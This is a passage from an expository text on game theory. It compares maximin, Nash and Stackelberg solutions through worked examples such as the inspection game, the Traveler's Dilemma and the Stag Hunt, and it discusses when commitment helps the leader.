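The ranking assumes that the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the row player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing the coin. If the row player has to commit to heads or tails, the column player shows the other side and the row player gets −1, which is less than both his Nash payoff and his security level.

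In a generic game, a leader who can commit only to a pure strategy does at least as well as in any pure-strategy equilibrium. The follower has only one best response to each pure strategy, so the leader can get his equilibrium payoff by committing to his part of the equilibrium. Pure commitment can also beat a mixed equilibrium. A company that could only promise to inspect everyone or no one would promise to inspect everyone and get −1 instead of the −2 it gets in equilibrium.

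A leader may also be able to rule out some actions without committing to a single one. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can bind themselves to a set of actions, as a firm might by promising to produce at least a certain amount. If the available sets are non-overlapping intervals that together cover all the leader's actions, his payoff lies between what he would get in simultaneous play and with full commitment. With other collections of sets, he may get less than his lowest payoff in simultaneous play.

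The guarantee also depends on there being only one follower. Suppose a café next to the concert hall earns 1 if Ana and Ben both go to the concert and 0 otherwise, and that its opening hours matter only slightly to them. In one Nash equilibrium of the three-player game, they go to the concert and the café gets 1. But if the café announces its hours first, Ana and Ben may still both go to the film, because neither would gain by switching alone. The café can then be sure only of 0. A leader can break a single follower's tie by changing the probabilities a little, but Ana and Ben aren't indifferent, so a small change has no effect on them. Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions about two-player games no longer hold with three or more players.

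### When does the leader do strictly better?

In a generic game, a pure optimal commitment and the follower's reply always form a Nash equilibrium, so a leader who earns more than every Nash payoff must be mixing. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that this can fail if there are ties:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 3 | 3, −1 |

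The only Nash equilibrium gives the row player 3/7. If he commits to row 1, the column player is indifferent, and a tiny probability of row 2 is enough to make her prefer column 2. His commitment value is therefore 2, and row 1 is his optimal commitment. But row 1 and column 2 don't form an equilibrium, because row 3 would earn him 3 against column 2. He can't gain by committing to sometimes play row 3, because she would switch to column 1 unless he also played row 2 at least four times as often as row 3, which would lower his payoff by more than row 3 raised it.

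A Nash equilibrium is *completely mixed* if both players use all their pure strategies. Leonardos and Melolidakis also show that, in a generic game, a player gets a strictly higher payoff by committing than in such an equilibrium, unless the player's equilibrium strategy is already a maximin strategy.

To see why, suppose the row player's equilibrium strategy *x* earns the same payoff against every column. This payoff must be *N*, so *x* guarantees *N*. No strategy guarantees more, because none earns more than *N* against the column player's equilibrium strategy. So *x* is a maximin strategy. If *x* is not a maximin strategy, its payoff must differ between columns. Since *N* is an average over all the columns, at least one column gives the row player more than *N*. The column player uses that column in equilibrium, so it is a best response to *x*, and the row player can induce it as leader.

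The inspection game meets the condition for both players. With an inspection rate of 0.1, the company earns much more against an honest buyer than against a cheat, so it gains by leading. With a cheating rate of 0.2, the buyer earns 2 without an inspection and −18 with one, so she would gain by leading too. Matching pennies is an exception, because a fair coin is a maximin strategy and earns 0 against both heads and tails.

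If the leader commits to his completely mixed equilibrium strategy and the follower plays the reply he prefers, her payoff is the same as in equilibrium, because she is indifferent between all her replies. This outcome therefore Pareto dominates the equilibrium. The leader may do better with another commitment, but then the follower's payoff may change.

### What happens to the follower?

A follower never gets less than her security level, because she sees the commitment and her best response earns at least as much as her maximin strategy would. But she may get less than in any Nash equilibrium. In Conitzer's game, she gets 1 both in the only equilibrium and when the row player commits to D. If he commits to the even mixture, she gets 0.5, her security level, so she would prefer him to have less power to commit.

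For generic games with two strategies each, Leonardos and Melolidakis find exactly when this happens. The follower does worse than at any Nash equilibrium if and only if all of these conditions hold:

- One of the leader's pure strategies strictly dominates the other.
- The leader has a mixture that makes the follower indifferent, and one of her replies to it gives him more than his Nash payoff.
- The follower's security level is below her Nash payoff.

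(If her reply gives the leader exactly his Nash payoff, he has more than one optimal commitment, and she may lose from one but not from another.)

The first condition matters because, in these small games, if neither of the leader's strategies dominates the other, every optimal commitment is also his strategy in some Nash equilibrium. The follower's best payoff against a given strategy doesn't depend on whether the leader commits to it, so she gets what she would get in that equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, the follower gets 1, the same as the driver who swerves in equilibrium.

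All three conditions hold in Conitzer's game. They also hold if inspecting a cheating buyer gives the company −12 instead of −6. With the −12 payoff, the company can deter cheating only by committing, which lowers the buyer's payoff from 10 to 0.

The third condition fails in the game that Turocy and von Stengel derive from the Prisoner's Dilemma, between an internet provider and a customer:

| | Customer: Buy | Customer: Don't buy |
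|---|---|---|
| **Provider: High quality** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Provider: Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low quality strictly dominates high quality for the provider, so without commitment the customer doesn't buy and both get 1. If the provider commits to high quality slightly more than half the time, the customer buys and the provider gets almost 2.5. The customer still gets about 1, and never less, because she can guarantee 1 by not buying, so the provider takes almost all the gain.

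Leonardos and Melolidakis leave open the exact conditions for larger games. Von Stengel and Zamir give a family of games in which each player has three strategies and the follower may do better or worse than in equilibrium, depending on one payoff.

Sometimes both players gain a great deal from commitment. In the *Traveler's Dilemma*, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two people each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the one who named the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by undercutting the other by 1 until both name 2, which is the only equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the best commitment is to name 100, 99 or 97 with probability 1/3 each. If the follower replies with 99, the leader gets 97, 99 or 99 respectively and the follower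 gets 101, 99 or 95, so both average 98⅓. The follower would do equally well with 98 or 97, but even if she chose 97, the leader would average 95⅔.

### Who would like to lead in the inspection game?

In the inspection game, the follower gets the same payoff as in the Nash equilibrium, whoever leads:

| | Security level | Nash payoff | Payoff as leader | Payoff as follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
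| **Inspector (company)** | −6 | −2 | −0.1 | −2 |
| **Inspectee (buyer)** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

As leader, the buyer cheats about one time in five, and the company doesn't inspect. She gets 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the company's expected loss from undetected cheating is 2.

Each player would rather lead than follow, but neither is harmed if the other leads. Both orders of moves Pareto dominate simultaneous play, which gives (−2, 0). The payoffs are (−0.1, 0) if the company leads and (−2, 2) if the buyer leads. The players can therefore agree that someone should lead, but not on who. The buyer never cheats if the company leads. If the buyer leads, they cheat as much as in equilibrium, but the company never catches them.

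### How large can the gain be?

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the leader's gain with two ratios. The *value of pure commitment* is the leader's payoff from the best pure commitment divided by the payoff without commitment. The *value of mixed commitment* is the same ratio for the best mixed commitment. In Conitzer's game, where the leader gets 1 without commitment, the two values are 2 and 2.5, so the best mixed commitment gives the leader 1.25 times the payoff of the best pure commitment.

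These ratios have no upper limit, even in games with two strategies each. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, proves this with a game in which ε is a small positive number:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | ε, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1 − ε, 1 |

U strictly dominates D, so without commitment the players choose U and L, and the row player gets ε. If he commits to D, the column player chooses R and he gets 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, commitment raises his payoff from 0.01 to 0.99, a factor of 99. Committing to a mixed strategy can matter just as much. If his payoff when they play D and R is 2ε instead of 1 − ε, the best pure commitment earns him 0.02, but a nearly even mixture earns him almost 0.51.

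The ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all the row player's payoffs in Conitzer's game doesn't change his preferences, but it lowers the value of mixed commitment from 2.5 to 3.5/2 = 1.75. A ratio of 99 is therefore less informative than it looks. Adding a constant doesn't change the gain as a share of the leader's payoff range. In Letchford's game, where the leader's payoffs run from 0 to 1, that share is 98%.

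The ratios are also unlimited in security games, and Letchford's example shows how a defender can gain from being predictable. A defender guards one of two targets, and an attacker chooses which to attack. The attacker gets 1 if her target is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. When she attacks the first target, the defender gets a tiny amount ε if he guards it and 0 if he doesn't. When she attacks the second, he gets 1 if he guards it and 1/2 if he doesn't. In the only Nash equilibrium, he guards each target half the time, and she almost always attacks the first, because if she attacked it less often, he would stop guarding it. His payoff is less than 2ε. If he openly guards the first target every time, she attacks the second and he gets 1/2. If he openly guards the first only slightly more than half the time, she still attacks the second, and he gets almost 3/4.

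Some kinds of game do limit the gain. Letchford considers *n* players who each send one unit of traffic through a network, where the cost of using a road is proportional to the number of players on it. If the leader's cheapest route would cost *c* with nobody else travelling, no commitment can bring the leader's cost below *c*. Without commitment, the leader could still take this route, which would cost at most *nc* even if all the others used every road on it. So commitment can reduce the leader's cost by a factor of at most *n*, which is 2 in a two-player game. Letchford constructs networks that reach this bound.

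*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) examines how the leader's gain depends on how much he can commit. In its model, the follower can tell only some of the leader's actions apart, and the leader can switch unnoticed between those that look the same. If all his actions look the same, he has no commitment power, and the most he can get is his highest payoff in any correlated equilibrium. If they all look different, he has full commitment power. Making more of them distinguishable never lowers his payoff, but the increase may be abrupt. In some games, a leader with nearly full commitment power gets little of the benefit, while in others a small amount of commitment power brings a large gain. In the paper's calculations for payoff tables of various sizes, dividing the leader's actions into two distinguishable groups gives most of the benefit.

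## When do the three solutions coincide?

Two solutions can give a player the same strategy without giving the same payoff, and vice versa, so we have to compare strategies and payoffs separately. In the inspection game, the company inspects one time in ten both in equilibrium and as leader, but it gets −2 in equilibrium and −0.1 as leader. In the game between Alfa and Beta, Alfa's maximin strategy is a fair coin toss, whereas in equilibrium he plays Top three quarters of the time, but his expected payoff is 3 either way.

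Payoffs are easier to check than strategies. A player's Nash payoffs lie between that player's security level and commitment value, so if those two are equal, every Nash payoff equals them. In games with ties, the upper end of the leader's payoff interval replaces the commitment value.

### Zero-sum games

In a simultaneous game, a player can't simply maximise their own payoff, because it depends on what the other player does. Leonardos and Melolidakis recount that von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore imagined games in which one player chooses a mixed strategy first. The row player goes first in the *minorant game*, and the column player goes first in the *majorant game*. In each game, the second player faces an ordinary maximisation problem whose solution the first player can predict, so the "best way of playing" has a clear meaning for both.

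Suppose the row player's payoffs are (0, 2) in the first row and (3, 1) in the second, and the column player loses whatever he gains. If he goes first and plays the first row with probability *p*, he gets 3(1 − *p*) when she replies with the first column and 1 + *p* when she replies with the second. She picks the column that leaves him with less, so his best choice is *p* = 1/2, which gives him 1.5. If she goes first and plays the first column with probability *q*, he gets the larger of 2(1 − *q*) and 1 + 2*q*. Her best choice is *q* = 1/4, and he again gets 1.5. When they choose simultaneously, he can still guarantee himself 1.5, and she can still prevent him from getting more.

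With pure strategies, one player would get 1 by going first and 2 by going second, so the two auxiliary games don't determine his payoff when both players move simultaneously.

In a zero-sum game, the strategies agree too. The follower's best response minimizes the leader's payoff, so the leader's best commitment is a maximin strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, the column player's strategy is a best response, so the row player gets the lowest payoff that his strategy can give him. That payoff is at least his security level, so his strategy is a maximin strategy. Conversely, if both players use maximin strategies, each gets at least their security level. The two levels add up to zero by the minimax theorem, so each player gets exactly that level and neither can gain by switching.

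Conitzer also argues that if the row player averaged less than the value of the game over repeated play, he should switch to a strategy that guarantees that value, and if he averaged more, the column player should switch to one that limits him to it. Conitzer would be suspicious of any solution concept that disagreed with maximin in zero-sum games.

### Strictly competitive games

A change of units can make a zero-sum game look like something else. Suppose the column player in the last example gets 10 − 4*a* whenever the row player gets *a*:

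| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, −2 | 1, 6 |

The payoffs in the four cells now add up to 10, 4, 1 and 7, but the players' preferences are the same as before, so their strategies are too. All three solutions give the row player 1.5 and the column player 4. We can recognise such a game by plotting its outcomes with one player's payoff on each axis. *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that the outcomes of a zero-sum game fall on a line of negative slope whatever units we use. Here the outcomes are (0, 10), (1, 6), (2, 2) and (3, −2), so the column player's payoff falls by 4 each time the row player's rises by 1.

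A game is *strictly competitive* if the two players rank all pairs of mixed strategies in opposite order, so that whenever one player is indifferent between two pairs, the other is too. Rescaled zero-sum games have this property. Aumann wrote in 1987 that no other games do, and some textbooks made the same claim, but other authors treated strictly competitive games as a broader class. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) found no proof of Aumann's claim in the literature and gave two.

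One of the proofs starts by choosing units so that the row player's payoffs and the column player's losses both run from 0 to 1. In the cell where he gets 1, she must lose 1. Otherwise she would lose more in some other cell, and both players would prefer the first cell to that one. For the same reason, she loses 0 in the cell where he gets 0.

Now suppose his table of payoffs and her table of losses differ somewhere, and consider the cell where they differ most. If the players start at a cell where both tables contain 0 and gradually shift probability towards a cell where both contain 1, his expected payoff changes continuously from 0 to 1. At some point it equals his payoff in the cell with the largest difference. He is then indifferent between that cell and the mixture, so she must be too. His expected payoff and her expected loss therefore differ by as much in the mixture as his payoff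 and her loss do in that cell. But the difference in the mixture is an average of the differences in the cells it uses, and the tables agree in at least one of those, so it must be smaller than the largest difference. This contradiction shows that the two tables are identical.

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) extends the result to players who can't use every mixture, provided that any mixture of two permitted strategies is also permitted. For example, a company may have only enough staff to inspect at most a tenth of its buyers. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a weighted zero-sum case of a security game in which the defender's mixed Nash and mixed Stackelberg payoffs are equal.

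The definition has to cover mixed strategies. In the following game, the players disagree about every pair of cells:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 8 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If the row player plays Top and the column player tosses a fair coin, their expected payoffs are (2, 4), which both prefer to the (1, 2) they get from Bottom and Left. The row player's security level and Nash payoff are both 1.6. If he commits to playing Top with probability slightly above 1/9, the column player replies with Right and his expected payoff is almost 1.78.

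### Unilaterally competitive games

In a strictly competitive game, the players have opposite preferences over every pair of outcomes, even when moving from one to the other would require both to change strategy. Kats and Thisse (1992), in *Unilaterally competitive games*, required this conflict only when one player changes strategy and the other doesn't. A game is *unilaterally competitive* if a player who gains by such a change always makes the other worse off. In the *weakly* unilaterally competitive version, the other player may be unaffected but never gains. In both versions, a change that doesn't affect the player's own payoff doesn't affect the other's either.

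Leonardos and Melolidakis give a short proof that a leader gains nothing from commitment in these games. Once the leader has committed to a mixed strategy, a follower who switches from a worse reply to a best response raises her own payoff, so the switch can't raise the leader's. If she has several best responses, they all give her the same payoff, so they all give the leader the same payoff too. Any best response therefore gives the leader the lowest payoff that the committed strategy can yield.

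Since this is true of every commitment, each strategy earns the leader exactly what it guarantees, so the best commitments are the maximin strategies. The commitment value therefore equals the security level, however the follower breaks ties, and the leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium must equal both.

A Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs is an example. The two suspects can stay silent or testify:

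| | Second stays silent | Second testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 5, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First testifies** | 6, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the first suspect switches from silence to testifying, he gains 1 and the second loses 3 or 2. If the second switches, she gains 1 or 2 and the first loses 5. The game is therefore unilaterally competitive, but it isn't strictly competitive, since both suspects prefer (5, 3) to (1, 2).

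- **Maximin:** Testifying guarantees the first suspect 1 and the second 2. Staying silent guarantees each of them 0, and mixing in some silence only lowers the guarantee.
- **Nash:** Testifying strictly dominates staying silent for both, so the only equilibrium gives them (1, 2).
- **Stackelberg:** If the first suspect commits to silence with probability *p*, the second still testifies, and he gets 1 − *p*, which is highest at *p* = 0. If the second leads, the first testifies whatever she does, so she does best by testifying too and gets 2.

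All three solutions give (1, 2), whoever leads, though both suspects would be better off if both stayed silent. Commitment doesn't help because silence is never the follower's best response. The internet provider, by contrast, gains by committing. If quality is high, the customer gains 1 by buying rather than not buying, and the provider gains 2, so the customer's best response is not the provider's worst case.

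The strategies agree as well. Kats and Thisse showed that, in some circumstances, players can combine strategies from different equilibria of a unilaterally competitive game and still be in equilibrium, unlike the two drivers in Chicken. De Wolf (1999), in *Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games*, proved that if such a game has an equilibrium, with any number of players, the equilibria are exactly the combinations of strategies that guarantee each player the value of the game. Leonardos and Melolidakis use De Wolf's work to show that a leader facing several followers in a weakly unilaterally competitive game still gets exactly the security level, whichever equilibrium the followers play, whereas the café's income depended on where Ana and Ben spent their evening.

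### A condition that doesn't need conflict everywhere

The proof for weakly unilaterally competitive games uses the fact that the follower's best response is the leader's worst case after every commitment. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that it's enough for this to be true of one commitment, as long as no other commitment could earn the leader more. Writing α(*x*, *j*) for the leader's payoff when he commits to *x* and the follower replies with *j*, the condition is that some strategy *x*₀ satisfies

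max over *j* in BR(*x*₀) of α(*x*₀, *j*) = min over all *j* of α(*x*₀, *j*) ≥ max over *j* in BR(*x*) of α(*x*, *j*) for every *x*.

The inequality means that *x*₀ gives the leader the most he could get from any commitment, even if the follower broke every tie in his favour. The equality means that *x*₀ guarantees him this payoff whatever the follower does. His security level therefore equals the top of his payoff interval, and so does every value between them.

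A game can meet this condition for both players even if their interests sometimes coincide:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 2, 3 |

From Top and Left, either player can switch and make both better off, so the game isn't even weakly unilaterally competitive. But Bottom strictly dominates Top, and Right strictly dominates Left. If the row player commits to Bottom, the column player replies with Right, the worse column for him, and he gets 2. Putting any probability on Top would lower his payoff. If the column player commits to Right, the row player replies with Bottom, the worse row for her, and she gets 3. The row player's security level, Nash payoff and commitment value are therefore all 2, and the column player's are all 3. The three solutions coincide in this game even though the players' interests conflict only around the solution.

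The condition may also hold for only one player. In an example from Leonardos and Melolidakis, the payoffs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first row and (−2, 1) and (−10, 0) in the second. The first row strictly dominates the second, and the row player gets 0 under all three solutions. The column player gets 1 in equilibrium and as leader, but can guarantee only 1/2, by choosing a column with a coin toss. The column player can predict from the row player's payoffs that the row player will choose the first row, but the maximin strategy does not take those payoffs into account.

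### Games that resemble zero-sum games but reward commitment

Aumann proposed a wider class in 1961 based on the *twisted equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can lower the other's payoff by switching strategy. A game is *almost strictly competitive* if some pair of strategies is both a Nash equilibrium and a twisted equilibrium, and if the two kinds of equilibrium give the same payoffs. At such a pair, the opponent can't lower a player's payoff, so the player's strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff. Each player's Nash payoff therefore equals their security level.

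The commitment value can be higher, however. A leader may find a strategy to which the follower's best response is good for both of them, and the equilibrium conditions don't exclude this because they only consider one player deviating alone. One way to exclude it is to require that the twisted equilibrium be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no pair of strategies Pareto dominates it. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet called these games *a-cooperative* and proved in 1980 that the leader gains nothing by committing in them. A follower never gets less than her security level, so if the leader got more than his, the outcome would Pareto dominate the one in which both get their security levels. This is impossible in an a-cooperative game.

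The three solutions can coincide at an outcome that isn't Pareto optimal, as the two suspects show. They can also coincide in a game that isn't almost strictly competitive. In the game where all three give (2, 3), Top and Left form a twisted equilibrium with payoffs (0, 0), because either player would help the other by switching.

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial looked for games that are zero-sum as far as best responses are concerned. A game is *strategically zero-sum* if there is a zero-sum game in which each player ranks their own strategies in the same way, whatever the opponent does. Moulin and Vial proved in 1978 that such a game always has one Nash equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as any other. Conitzer's game belongs to this class, although the leader can raise his payoff in it from 1 to 2.5:

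| | Conitzer's game: L | Conitzer's game: R | Zero-sum counterpart: L | Zero-sum counterpart: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, −2 | 3, −3 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In both games, the row player always prefers U to D, and the column player prefers L if the probability of U is above 1/2 and R if it is below. Both games therefore have the same equilibrium, U and L. In the zero-sum counterpart, the row player gets 2 under all three solutions. He could make her choose R by playing U just under half the time, but then he would get less than 1.5. In Conitzer's game, by contrast, he wants her to choose R.

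Games with the same best responses are *best-response equivalent*, and Leonardos and Melolidakis show how little this reveals about the value of commitment:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom, so in equilibrium the players choose Top and Left and get (3, 3). The row player's security level is also 3. If he commits to playing Top slightly less than a third of the time, she replies with Right and he gets almost 9⅓. If his payoffs in the right-hand column are lowered from 10 and 9 to 2 and 1, Top still beats Bottom by the same amounts and her payoffs don't change, so the equilibrium and its payoffs stay the same. But his commitment value falls from 9⅓ to 3, and his security level falls from 3 to 2.

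*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) uses the general fact behind this example. Adding a number that depends only on the opponent's action to a player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged, because the player can't affect which number they get. A Nash equilibrium depends only on how players compare their own strategies, while the security level and the commitment value also depend on how much a player cares which action the opponent takes. So if a game resembles a zero-sum game only in its best responses, we can't infer either value from that resemblance.

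### The Traveler's Dilemma

In Basu's story, the two players are travellers, and an airline has broken their identical souvenirs. The number each player names is the price they claim. The airline pays both travellers the lower price, plus 2 for the one who named it and minus 2 for the other.

A cautious traveller names 2, which guarantees the security level of 2. Any higher number earns 0 if the other traveller names 2, so putting any probability on higher numbers lowers the guarantee.

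The equilibrium takes longer to find. Naming 99 does better than naming 100 against 99 and 100 but only equally well against anything lower, so it only weakly dominates naming 100. Naming 99 about nine times in ten, and each lower number a tenth as often as the one above it, strictly dominates naming 100. Against any number, the gain from sometimes matching or slightly undercutting it outweighs the loss from more rarely going much too low. Once both travellers have ruled out 100, the same argument rules out 99, then 98, and so on. When only 3 and 2 remain, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both travellers get 3 if they both name 3, and 2 if they both name 2. Otherwise the one who names 2 gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by naming 2 whatever the other names, so both name 2.

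The pair in which both travellers name 2 is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of rationalizable strategies and the only correlated equilibrium. It is also a twisted equilibrium, because naming 2 does the most harm to the other traveller. The game is therefore almost strictly competitive, and its maximin and Nash solutions have the same strategies and payoffs.

A traveller who can commit does far better. If he commits to 100, the other names 99 and he gets 97. He would get more against 99 by sometimes naming something else, since naming 99 himself would earn him 99, naming 98 would earn him 100, and naming 97 would earn him 99. But he has to keep 99 attractive to her. Leonardos and Melolidakis's solution, in which he names 100, 99 and 97 with probability 1/3 each, gives her these payoffs:

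| Follower names | If leader names 100 | If leader names 99 | If leader names 97 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 97⅓ |
| 99 | 101 | 99 | 95 | 98⅓ |
| 98 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 98⅓ |
| 97 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 98⅓ |
| 96 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

When he names 99, she would get 1 more by naming 98 than by naming 99. When he names 97, she would get 2 more by naming 97 than by naming 99. When he names 100, she gets 1 more by naming 99 than by naming 98, and 2 more than by naming 97. To keep her at 99, he must therefore name 100 at least as often as 99 and at least as often as 97, so he names each of the three a third of the time. Naming 98 would earn him the most, but it gives her such a strong incentive to name a lower number that he would have to name 100 twice as often as 98, and that mixture earns him only 98.

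He can break her tie between 99, 98 and 97 by naming 100 with probability 0.34 and the other two numbers in his mix with probability 0.33 each. Her only best response is then 99, and he still gets 98.32. His payoff approaches 98⅓ as he moves the three probabilities closer to ⅓, so his commitment value is 98⅓. The game is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which of them leads.

Leonardos and Melolidakis consider this a more acceptable solution than naming 2, partly because it is much closer to what people do in experiments. But the travellers in the story choose simultaneously and can't bind themselves, so the commitment value doesn't explain why they would name high numbers. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* also gives high payoffs, and it doesn't need a leader. Each player decides whether to follow a mediator's recommendation before hearing it. If the mediator tells both travellers to name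 100 or both to name 98, with equal probability, each gets 99 on average. Choosing a number independently would earn at most 99 on average, so neither gains by refusing. This isn't an ordinary correlated equilibrium, because a traveller who hears "100" would rather name 99.

The dilemma also shows that extra options can hurt a player in equilibrium. Suppose the first traveller could name only 100. The second would name 99, and the first would get 97. If he can also name 99, she names 98 and he gets 96. Each further number added to his list, down to 3, lowers his payoff by another 1. When he can name anything from 3 to 100, she names 2 and he gets 0. Adding 2 to his list raises his payoff only to 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis call this an undesired property of the Nash equilibrium, since new options never lower a player's own security level or commitment value. A follower of Schelling might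 reply that the traveller who can name only 100 has, in effect, already committed himself.

### The Stag Hunt

Commitment isn't always a way to escape the equilibria of a game. In the Stag Hunt, which takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch hares alone. Suppose their payoffs differ:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
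|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 5, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 3 |

Hunting hare guarantees the first hunter 2 and the second 3, and neither can guarantee more, so hare is the maximin choice for both. Both hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, but so is hunting the stag together, which is better for both. In a third equilibrium, the first hunts stag with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 2/5, and their expected payoffs are again 2 and 3.

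If one hunter can commit before the other chooses, both hunt the stag, whichever of them leads. When the first hunter leads, the second gets 4 by joining and 3 by hunting hare. When the second leads, the first gets 5 by joining and 2 by hunting hare. Each hunter's commitment value is their highest payoff in the table, so it doesn't matter to them who leads. The leader doesn't need a binding promise, because switching to hare while the other hunts the stag would lower the leader's payoff.

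In this game, each player's security level is their lowest Nash payoff and their commitment value is their highest. Risk dominance selects the same outcome as maximin, in which both hunt hares, even though both players prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt the stag. A hunter who abandons the stag alone loses 3 or 1, depending on the player, and one who abandons the hares alone loses 2 or 3. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant because the product of its losses is 6, compared with 3 for the stag equilibrium.

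The leader's advantage here depends on the follower caring which outcome occurs. Leonardos and Melolidakis give a game in which the follower gets 1 in every cell and the leader's payoffs are (−1, 2) in one row and (−2, 0) in the other. The players' interests never conflict, but the leader can guarantee only −1, because the follower has no reason to choose the column that would give the leader 2.

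## Can a cautious player do as well as in equilibrium, or better?

In the inspection game, the company does better when both players use their maximin strategies (−1) than in the Nash equilibrium (−2), and the buyer gets 0 in both cases. This is true even though the company's maximin strategy guarantees it only −6.

The case for caution is stronger in games where the guarantee itself is as high as the Nash payoff.

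### Unprofitable games

John Harsanyi called a game *unprofitable* if its equilibrium pays the players no more than their security levels. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give an example that he discussed in 1964:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 4/5, so the column player gets 1.6 from either column. The column player chooses Left with probability 1/2, so the row player gets 1.5 from either row.

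Each player can guarantee the same amount with a different mixture. If he chooses Top with probability 1/4, he gets 1.5 whatever she does. If she chooses Left with probability 2/5, she gets 1.6 whatever he does. The equilibrium strategies are riskier:

| Strategy | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player, equilibrium** (Top 4/5) | 0.4, against Right | 2.6, against Left |
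| **Row player, maximin** (Top 1/4) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Column player, equilibrium** (Left 1/2) | 1.5, against Top | 2, against Bottom |
| **Column player, maximin** (Left 2/5) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The row player risks 1.1 by using his equilibrium strategy, and the column player risks only 0.1.

The game is unprofitable only if the players choose simultaneously. If the row player can commit to choosing Top with probability slightly below 4/5, the column player replies with Left, and the row player gets almost 2.6. If the column player leads instead, she chooses Left with probability slightly below 1/2, the row player replies with Bottom, and she gets almost 2.

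### Should the players use maximin or equilibrium strategies?

Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, wanted a theory that gives every game a single pair of payoffs, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does only for zero-sum games. He started from postulates about rational behaviour and what rational players expect of each other. Ismail reports that one of these postulates is that players should use their maximin strategies in unprofitable games.

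Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, considered a game with the same incentives as the one between Alfa and Beta. Their game is also unprofitable, because its security levels and Nash payoffs are both (3, 4). They didn't know what to recommend, but thought maximin seemed preferable. Their main purpose was to cast doubt on minimax strategies in some zero-sum games, so they weren't defending caution in general. Aumann was firmer in 1985, when he wrote that it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

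The argument is easiest to follow in a game from Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*:

| | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin and expect a payoff of 1. Either can get 1 for certain by playing safe. If the row player tosses the coin and the column player plays safe, the row player expects only 0.5. His equilibrium strategy can therefore leave him worse off than playing safe, and even in equilibrium it gives him no more on average.

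Defenders of equilibrium reply that a pair of maximin strategies isn't self-enforcing. If the column player expects the row player to play safe, she can get 2 instead of 1 by gambling. In Harsanyi's example, a player who expects the other to be cautious can also do better by deviating. The column player can choose Left and get 3.25 instead of 1.6, and the row player can choose Bottom and get 1.6 instead of 1.5. So if a theory recommends maximin to both players, and both know this, each has a reason to ignore the recommendation. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem supports this reply, because it implies that when rational players know each other's payoffs and expectations, those expectations form an equilibrium.

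But the equilibrium is only weakly self-enforcing. Shachat and colleagues point out that a player who mixes in equilibrium would do equally well with any other mixture of the same pure strategies. If the row player in Harsanyi's example expects the column player to choose Left half the time, his maximin strategy earns him 1.5, the same as his equilibrium strategy. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that whenever an equilibrium gives a player exactly his security level, all his maximin strategies are best responses to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. In such a game, a player can expect his opponent to play the equilibrium, play maximin himself, and still get at least his equilibrium payoff on average if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

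The column player may guess that he will do this and choose Left. She then gets 3.25. He could have got 3 by choosing Top, but he still gets the 1.5 he was counting on. So the objection only slightly weakens maximin as advice to a player who can't predict the opponent. It weakens maximin more as a prediction of what both players will do, because each would have to overlook a profitable reply to the other.

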